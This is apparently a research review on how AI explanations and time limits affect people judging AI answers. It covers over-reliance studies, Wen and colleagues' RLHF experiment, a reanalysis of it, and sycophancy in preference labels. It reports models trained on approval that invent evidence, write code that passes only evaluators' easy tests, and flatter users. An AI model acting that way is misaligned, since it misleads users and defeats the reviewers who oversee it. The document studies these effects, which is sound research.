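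Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory. Among those given 30 minutes, participants who had the chatbot from the start remembered less than those who never had it. Extra time greatly improved recall for people who started alone, but not for those who started with the chatbot. More time may therefore do little to improve reviewers' knowledge of the sources if they begin with an AI summary.

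Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot only for the last third of that time wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments.

The researchers found no case in their tests where this chatbot misrepresented a document, so the experiment doesn't measure acceptance of wrong answers. But it suggests that even an accurate AI can leave people less prepared to catch a later error. People may not realise this, because participants rated their own critical thinking about the same across conditions.

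## Wrong answers with fluent explanations and no time limit

Shaw and Nave didn't test their chatbot's answers without the explanations, but several other teams have compared answers with and without explanations, using text from language models. Those teams set no deadlines, so their results show how explanations affect people who have time to read them.

### More acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

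In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues ran one of the early experiments, a fact-checking task with only 16 people in each condition. Explanations made people rely on the language model more, including when it was wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contradicted itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found both effects again in a larger experiment that also tested links to sources (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025).

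Researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. One said a fuller explanation would make them more able to rely on the answer. Others asked for sources, or lost trust when ChatGPT was inconsistent. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance, so they could vary whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links.

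Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers by less, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. So links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept any answer. Both made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

People relied on a wrong answer less when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. However, the contradictions occurred naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have been unusual in other ways. Better models presumably contradict themselves less often, so this warning sign may become rarer.

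*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. To cancel out that gain, explanations would have to lower accuracy by about 17 points when the AI was wrong. A hospital's average accuracy could therefore rise while its doctors accept more of the AI's mistakes.

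### Arguments that change people's minds

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured people's beliefs before and after they saw the AI's verdict. The 589 participants rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Some then saw only a label marking the statement true or false. Others also saw a reason, which the researchers generated by having GPT-3 complete a sentence that began with words such as "This is false because". The researchers call feedback "deceptive" when it supports the wrong verdict.

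For news headlines, wrong labels alone did a lot of damage, and wrong explanations added to it.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief from a wrong label | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change from a wrong explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the effect of the wrong label a little over 40% larger in both cases. Correct labels moved beliefs in the right direction, with or without explanations. Wrong explanations had less effect when their logic was invalid, so people weren't just responding to the presence of a reason. People who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test were not significantly better protected.

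Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They suggest that novelty and emotional content could explain this. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change beliefs. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can move up by only half a point, but can move down by 3.5. So this comparison is weak evidence that language models produce more persuasive arguments for falsehoods than for truths.

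The researchers generated several explanations for each headline, ranked them automatically and kept the ones that suited the experiment. But they used GPT-3, a very old model, and current models write much more convincing arguments.

### When the reader can't check the answer

Some reviewers have to judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation with maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

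Five groups of 25 people saw different material. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before giving its answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show. A fourth saw an explanation that another model had written afterwards to argue that the answer was right. The last group saw two explanations, one for the answer and one against it. The table includes d′ and c, calculated from the group percentages.

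| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.2 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.6 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 | −0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw nothing, and accepted many more right ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was as high as that of people who saw paired arguments. The main difference between these two groups was that traces also made people more willing to accept answers in general. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only the paired arguments helped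 people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this for traces.

The one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for that change would run from about −10 to +18 points. For the paired arguments, which lowered acceptance by 7 points, the interval would run from about −21 to +7. Neither result is strong evidence alone, although the rise agrees with what Kim and colleagues found in their larger sample.

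The "false trust" in the title is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, not the false acceptance rate. It was 47% with no explanation and 41% to 44% with the different kinds of explanation. Every kind lowered this share because people accepted more right answers.

Paired arguments are still a promising idea. A reader who can't verify a calculation may be able to see that the case against it is stronger than the case for it. Among people who thought they might solve the problem given more time, 64% of judgements were correct with both arguments and 47% with the answer alone. But among people who said they already knew the answer, 62% were correct with both arguments and 80% with neither. This group was probably small, since the researchers tried to recruit people who couldn't solve the problems. If the difference is real, though, an argument against a right answer could lead an expert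 to reject it.

People also seem to have treated an explanation they found helpful as a sign that the answer was right. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they judged 87% of the answers correct, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful. They were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (67% compared with 56%), because most of those answers were wrong. A confusing trace was therefore a useful warning, which a tidy explanation written afterwards removes. People rated these tidy explanations as helpful most often.

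### Persuasive wording and the time it takes

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively the explanations were worded. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw nothing else, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

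People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was less certain with the mildly persuasive wording and smaller with the extreme wording, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

More reliance on an AI that is usually right should raise accuracy, so the flat result needs explaining. If explanations raise agreement by R points when the AI is right and by W points when it is wrong, accuracy changes by

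0.7R − 0.3W

If agreement with right and wrong predictions rises by 5 points each, accuracy rises by only 2 points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. For accuracy to stay the same, agreement with wrong predictions has to rise 2.3 times as much as agreement with right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that wrong predictions accounted for much of the increase in agreement. People without explanations were fairly good at following right predictions more often than wrong ones, and people with explanations were worse at it.

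The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations and 23% to 24% with the two persuasive kinds. This difference wasn't significant.

Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed decisions, and decision times varied more between people when the wording was persuasive. The explanations appeared word by word, and timing started only once the last word was on the screen, so the measured delay excludes most of the reading time.

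That time had no consequences for participants in this experiment, but it would for a reviewer with a quota. Someone who has to check 200 answers in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each. If every answer comes with a 150-word explanation and the reviewer reads 240 words a minute, the explanations take about 38 seconds each, or just over two hours a day. The reviewer then has to skip some explanations, spend less time on the evidence or fall behind. Variable decision times make this worse. If one answer takes five minutes, the reviewer falls 156 seconds behind and has to spend about ten seconds less on each of the next 16 to catch up.

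Long explanations can therefore create time pressure even when the quota hasn't changed. If so, experiments without a time limit understate the harm that explanations do in a busy workplace, where reading them leaves less time for checking. But busy reviewers may skip the explanation, and a good explanation might save more time than it takes to read by showing reviewers where to look.

### Screening entries for a health competition

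Those experiments all used questions with a known answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied a more subjective kind of review. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social aims. 228 people screened 48 real entries to a health equity challenge, making 3,002 decisions, or about 13 each, on whether an entry was good enough for the next round.

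*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that the screeners were 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community. They made some decisions without AI, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and written reasons. The written reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, or failing it on a factual criterion. But when it recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. The effect was as large for experts as for volunteers.

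One plausible reason is that screeners could check a factual objection against the application more easily than an objection such as a lack of originality. Screeners who clicked more when the AI raised a factual objection were also more likely to overrule it. But they might have already disagreed and clicked more to find support, so this doesn't show that checking more closely made them disagree.

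The 2025 conference paper reports that AI advice, with or without written reasons, led to better decisions than people made alone, but that the reasons added no further improvement. It also reports some evidence that the reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. A later version of the research is firmer on this point. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that written reasons "substantially" increased the number of entries that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. In this version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons.

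Another account of the later version, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, adds that the written reasons led screeners to advance fewer weak entries. Screeners agreed with about 75% of the recommendations whether or not they saw reasons, and people working without AI reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time. Since agreement hardly changed, the reasons can't have made people much more deferential overall. They seem to have made people more willing to reject entries, and so to follow more of the AI's rejections, both right and wrong.

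In a competition, that shift toward rejection is harder to correct than a shift toward acceptance, because the next round of judging can remove a weak entry, but nobody looks again at a good one that was rejected. The panel's verdict is only expert opinion, though, so some of the "wrong" rejections may be reasonable disagreements.

Lane and Boussioux (2025) describe the screening as work with a high cognitive load. But the experiment had no comparison group with less to do, so it doesn't show whether the load made the written reasons more persuasive.

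### Length and confidence as signs of quality

Readers can also judge an explanation by features that have little to do with its content, such as its length. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) cites persuasion research in which people accepted longer and more elaborate messages more readily, including nine weak arguments for an exam that wouldn't affect them. The paper also explains why longer reasoning could have the opposite effect: it gives readers more to check, which should help those who know something about the subject that the AI doesn't.

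In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged 15 answers to critical thinking questions. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis and a conclusion in 42 to 150 words. Seven of the answers were wrong. The table gives the estimated acceptance rates.

| Length of the response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | 95% interval for wrong answers |
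|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | 58–87% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 29–64% |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 51–83% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be best, but seven wrong answers, about two for each length, are weak evidence for this. The researchers sorted existing answers by length afterwards rather than writing short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so the medium ones may have contained more obvious mistakes.

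The researchers left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so each wrong answer contradicted the analysis just above it. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that there was "a switch at the end". Across the three lengths, though, people still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that contradictions made people more careful, but evidently many readers don't notice them, even in a text of 100 words.

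Designers can make confidence a more informative cue. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from its output probabilities. People who saw the default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and their confidence was worse than the models' at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, though people's confidence generally remained less accurate than the models'. If hurried reviewers rely more on cues, this matching should help them too, but only when the model is less confident in its wrong answers.

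A plain number may help people catch errors just as well, with less reading. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors after reading an explanation and 37.5% after seeing its estimated probability of being right, which correspond to false acceptance rates of about 84% and 63%. In a revised version of their paper, the researchers report that the differences among the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and conclude that no single kind works best for every task. The gap between 16% and 38% is large enough to test again with more people.

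### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that some explanations reduce false acceptance and others don't because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. This explains the results of the maze experiments, in which a highlighted path reduced false acceptance and turn-by-turn directions didn't. Stanford HAI reports that Vasconcelos applies the same reasoning to an earlier reading comprehension experiment, in which people could check the AI by reading the passage themselves or by working through its summary and explanation. The two were equally hard, so it isn't surprising that many people accepted the answer without checking.

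A simple formula captures the idea. Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the answer is wrong, q the chance that checking would reveal the error, and V what catching an error is worth to the reviewer, measured in time. Checking is worthwhile if it takes less time than

p × q × V

Suppose the reviewer thinks 10% of answers are wrong, expects a check to catch 80% of errors and would spend up to ten minutes to catch one error. The reviewer should then be willing to spend up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 600 = 48 seconds on a check. That is enough for a five-second check that follows a highlighted path, but not for three minutes of redoing the task.

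Persuasion and time pressure both reduce this limit. If a fluent explanation lowers the reviewer's estimate of p from 10% to 5%, the limit falls to 24 seconds. If a quota makes each second twice as valuable, it also falls to 24 seconds. With both, it falls to 12. A reviewer would therefore still make a 20-second check under either influence alone but not under both, which would be an interaction between explanations and load.

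The formula predicts no such interaction when a check takes five seconds, because the reviewer would check in every case, or when it takes three minutes, because the reviewer would never check. An experiment might therefore miss the interaction just because its answers were too easy or too hard to check. No one seems to have tested this prediction by varying the checking time, the explanation and the time limit together.

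Some results are also hard to explain with the cost-benefit account. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, people could have caught the errors by comparing two neighbouring parts of a short text, but they mostly didn't. Nearly half of the medical students who opened the right page of the drug reference while the alerts were wrong still missed the danger. Making an answer easy to check isn't enough if people don't know what to compare. The highlighted path through a wall worked partly because anyone who looked at it could see the mistake.

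## Timed evaluators judging a model trained on human approval

Many of the models that produced those explanations had gone through RLHF, but none of the experiments compared a model before and after it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues made that comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people 3 or 10 minutes to judge each output and found that people approved a larger share of the wrong outputs after RLHF. The paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2025, and a reanalysis presented there a year later challenged how Wen and colleagues had trained their models.

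### Correctness, approval and the training signal

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an output. Developers want true correctness, but establishing it can take several careful people with no time limit, which is too expensive for every output. Human judgement is one evaluator's assessment of the output in limited time. The training signal is a cheap automatic stand-in for human judgement, usually a reward model.

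Training directly increases only the reward a model receives. Because a reward model picks up the mistakes that labellers share, the model being trained can score higher without being right more often. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

A simplified formula shows when this is likely:

training signal = a × correctness + b × persuasiveness

If *a* is large and the model can find the right answer, training should make it more accurate. If *a* is close to zero, or the model cannot find the right answer, it can raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. The later dispute is mostly about which of these situations the experiment created.

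A model can earn a high training score without misleading people. In earlier research, a model trained to maximise an automatic score for summaries produced barely readable text that anyone would reject. A model misleads people only if they share the weaknesses it exploits in the training signal, so Wen and colleagues needed human evaluators to test their hypothesis.

### Stories, programs and deadlines

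The reading task used questions from the *QuALITY* dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) about stories and articles that average around 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A small language model, Llama-2-7B, chose an option and argued for it.

They trained this model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, which learned from people's judgements of similar arguments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The other used a general reward model, which learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one.

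In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for this task. In a pilot, they noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

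This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgements, while true correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with them. The correlation between two evaluators' judgements was 0.63, so the easy tests predicted one evaluator's judgement nearly as well as another evaluator's judgement did. But no human ratings went into this training, so it is RLHF only in a loose sense.

The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to read the question, the model's argument and as much of the story as they could, and then decide which answer was right. The 10 programming evaluators were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

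Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly or worked carelessly in a practice round, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. Ordinary reviewers might therefore accept more wrong outputs than the evaluators who remained.

Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a mistaken one. Programmers' pay also depended on how confident they said they were:

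| Programmer's judgement | Full confidence | 75% confidence | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $9 | $4 | $2 |
| Mistaken | $1 | $2 | $2 |

A programmer who has a probability p of being correct can expect to earn 1 + 8p dollars by claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p dollars by claiming 75%. Full confidence pays more whenever p is above one sixth, so it is the best choice even when guessing. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. In both tasks, catching an error paid no more than confirming a right answer, so evaluators had no special reason to be cautious.

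### More approval without more correctness

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved more of their outputs.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
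| Mistaken judgements after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in approval of all outputs | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The false acceptance rates include only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the trained model making its mistakes on different questions.

Each comparison had about 100 such questions. If each output got one independent judgement, the 95% interval would run from about 11 to 38 points for the 24-point rise on reading questions, and from about 5 to 32 points for the 18-point rise on programs. The error rate also rose for 71% and 76% of the individual readers under the two reward models, and for 90% of the programmers. These changes were statistically significant, though only just for the programmers (p = 0.049).

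People might simply have become readier to accept any output, but the figures suggest otherwise. Extra approvals of wrong outputs raise both the approval rate and the error rate. Extra approvals of right outputs raise the approval rate but lower the error rate. If the model's accuracy stays the same, then

change in right outputs approved = ½ × (change in approval − change in errors)

as a share of all outputs. This comes to about −5 points for the task-specific reward, +1 for the general reward and 0 for programs. The additional approvals therefore went almost entirely to wrong outputs, which suggests poorer discrimination more than a lower acceptance threshold. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up mistaken more often than if they had tossed a coin.

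Wen and colleagues counted an output as accepted only if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. Some of the rise in acceptance could therefore come from evaluators who moved from "unsure" to mild agreement.

### The errors that got through

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes before and after training. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program after training, compared with 540 seconds before, and wrote slightly more tests with more variety.

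In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the model stuck to one answer and supported it with plausible invented statistics or selective quotations, and its faulty reasoning was harder to spot. Readers therefore saw fewer of the contradictions that had made people wary in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

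After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas before training they typically failed the first. In one case, the program written after training passed the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official tests, while the one written before training passed 58% of the official tests. The programs written after training were also more tangled and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests.

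### Everyone had a time limit

Every evaluator had a time limit, and Wen and colleagues never varied it, so we can't tell from their study whether time pressure caused the mistakes. The limit doesn't explain why people accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained, because it was the same before and after. But if evaluators had had an hour, the increase might have been much smaller or just as large.

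The three-minute limit was tight, at least for readers. At 240 words a minute, the average story takes 16 minutes to read, so they had time for less than a fifth of it. With more time, they could have searched the story for a quotation and found that it was invented, but they might have missed a subtle fallacy even after reading the whole story.

Other research with the same kind of questions gives a rough idea of how much time matters. Pang and colleagues gave people 45 seconds per question, with no AI argument, and most of them got about half of the questions wrong. When people could read the whole text without a time limit, the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. The gap is partly deliberate, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that only hurried readers got wrong.

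Small changes in the time limit may have little effect on accuracy. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges 90 seconds with the story and showed some of them human-written arguments for both answers. In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Even two minutes is far too short to read the story, so people may have skimmed in much the same way under all three limits.

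A follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges were right about 75% of the time without arguments and 73% with them, not a significant difference. Wen and colleagues' readers were right less than 60% of the time even before the model's training. But the judges in the follow-up also saw relevant extracts from the story and had done well in a pilot, so the two extra minutes may have contributed little to their higher accuracy.

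Timed evaluators can also get worse at judging a model's answers when nobody trains the model to win approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to solve school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. Evaluators may make more errors after training because the outputs have become harder to read, so a rise in errors doesn't prove that the model learned to persuade.

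Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by also training their models on true correctness and testing these models on 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the original training signals. This supports their view that the choice of training signal mattered. But on reading questions, these models' arguments were often unconvincing and left people "unsure", which counted as a rejection. The lower rate therefore may not mean that people could detect the errors.

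### A reward model that never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the experiment's code and reran part of the training. It found that the reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument during training, but not the story, so they had no way to distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

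The model in training also received little of the story, because the code cut each text to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

That left little room for training to improve accuracy. If a model knows the answer to 13% of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest, it will be right on

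0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 ≈ 57%

of them. In the terms of the earlier formula, a was near zero and the model usually couldn't find the right answer anyway. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter for about 98% of questions, whatever the question was.

They then gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can handle longer texts, asked it to reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations were genuine. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, though a training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. When they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

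This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary RLHF fails to make a model more accurate on this task. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They defined "reward hacking" as a rising training score with falling accuracy, and no longer found it after the changes. But a model could become both more accurate and more convincing when it is wrong, and their measure would not detect the second change.

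Suppose the false acceptance rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Out of 100 answers, people would accept about 24 wrong ones before training (51 × 0.467) and about 20 afterwards (28 × 0.702), so users would be slightly better off overall. But a reviewer whose job is to catch errors would do much worse, missing 70% of them instead of 47%.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model. The task-specific reward model had the same problem with missing stories, so its results are in doubt too. The programming result is less affected, though the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model, so they don't know how much these limits contributed.

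### Is a missing story a fair stand-in for a hurried reader?

Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design. They argued that evaluators with little time can't check a long article, so a reward model without access to the article imitates them realistically. The first author also noted that judges in the earlier debate research hadn't read the full story. In their reply to the reanalysis, they added that popular training software often shortens long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to do the same. They stand by the word "unintended" because they never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for deception.

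This defence is partly right. A labeller who reads only the argument will give much the same ratings as a reward model that is given only the argument. But even hurried labellers check some things. If they looked up one quotation in ten, invented quotations would score worse on average across thousands of ratings. A reward model could learn to penalise them, but only if it had access to the story. Chandna and colleagues also note that judges in the debate research had a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions withholding the story. That paper describes its methods as "standard, innocuous practices".

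The defence also treats missing information as time pressure. According to Wen and colleagues, the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. If they couldn't see the whole story, extra time wouldn't have shown them the rest. The training therefore doesn't show what a model would learn from hurried labellers, even though the evaluators who later judged the model's outputs were hurried.

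Other evidence suggests that selecting for approval can make wrong answers more convincing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* includes an experiment in which a single AI adviser argued for an answer that could be right or wrong. As the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became less accurate, because persuasiveness increased more for wrong answers than for right ones. When two AIs argued for opposite answers, selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. The harm may therefore depend on whether the reader sees only one side.

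*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%. In the Marketplace test, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). This supports the concern about ordinary RLHF, but counting misleading phrases doesn't measure how many wrong answers a reader would accept, or how time pressure would affect that. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

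The human results still hold for these particular outputs. People with three or ten minutes approved many of the wrong ones, and approved more of them after the model was trained. But a normal RLHF process might not have produced such outputs, especially in the reading task.

### What a decisive repeat would vary

Time pressure could lead labellers to give ratings that teach a model to persuade, and could then lead evaluators to miss the model's errors. A repeat of the study should vary the time given to both groups. One reward model would learn from labels that people gave in three minutes, and another from labels by people who had time to read the whole story. Both reward models, and the models they train, would need access to the full text. A separate group of evaluators would then have either three minutes or about twenty to judge outputs from before and after each kind of training.

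Some evaluators should also see the model's answer without its argument. Wen and colleagues always showed the argument in the reading task, so their experiment can't separate the effects of reading an argument and seeing which answer the model chose. A model trained on whether its answers are actually correct would help separate persuasion from other changes in the writing.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger. With about 100 wrong outputs in each of four conditions, it would have 80% power only for an interaction between training and time of about 28 points, which is larger than the whole effect of training that Wen and colleagues measured. Detecting a 10-point interaction would again require about 770 wrong outputs per condition. If evaluators had three minutes per output in half the conditions and twenty in the others, and used all their time, judging the wrong outputs alone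 would take about 590 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire human study.

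## Preference labels that reward confident and agreeable answers

Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for hurried evaluators to train their models. Ordinary RLHF starts from preference labels, which several teams have analyzed to see what kinds of answers people approve. The best-known analyses date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer work supports their finding about confident answers but revises their finding about agreeable ones.

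### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a mistaken view. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether preference labels encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 then compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the crowdworkers' choices:

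P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that the labels give to that feature.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of labels it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points (from 50% to 56%, a weight of 0.24). Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though assertiveness was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

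Small weights can matter because they add up. Suppose truthfulness, agreement and assertiveness each had a weight of 0.2. A response that was less truthful but more agreeable and assertive would then win 55% of the time.

GPT-4 rated which response was more truthful and could have missed the same errors as the crowdworkers. The regression also can't distinguish harmful agreement from agreement with a user who is right.

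In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they prepared a persuasive paragraph that agreed with the user and a correction that explained the mistake. The comparison favored the agreeable paragraph, because the researchers told a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

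The first comparison used the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant from the AI developer Anthropic. The model scored the sycophantic paragraph above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. The sycophantic paragraph usually scored lower than corrections with an explanation, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Both figures come from the reward model's scores, not from human choices.

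In the human test, five crowdworkers judged each pair, for 1,330 choices in total. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues describe the share who preferred the sycophantic answer as "non-negligible". The workers didn't hold the misconceptions, so the experiment shows that persuasive writing can lead a neutral judge to prefer a false answer, which is closer to false acceptance than to flattery. The workers could not look anything up. They had no deadline, and every correction came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how time pressure or explanations affected their choices.

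*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with three datasets and a grader that first classified the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or otherwise uncertain. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
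|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This makes the simple explanation that labellers teach models to flatter less convincing.

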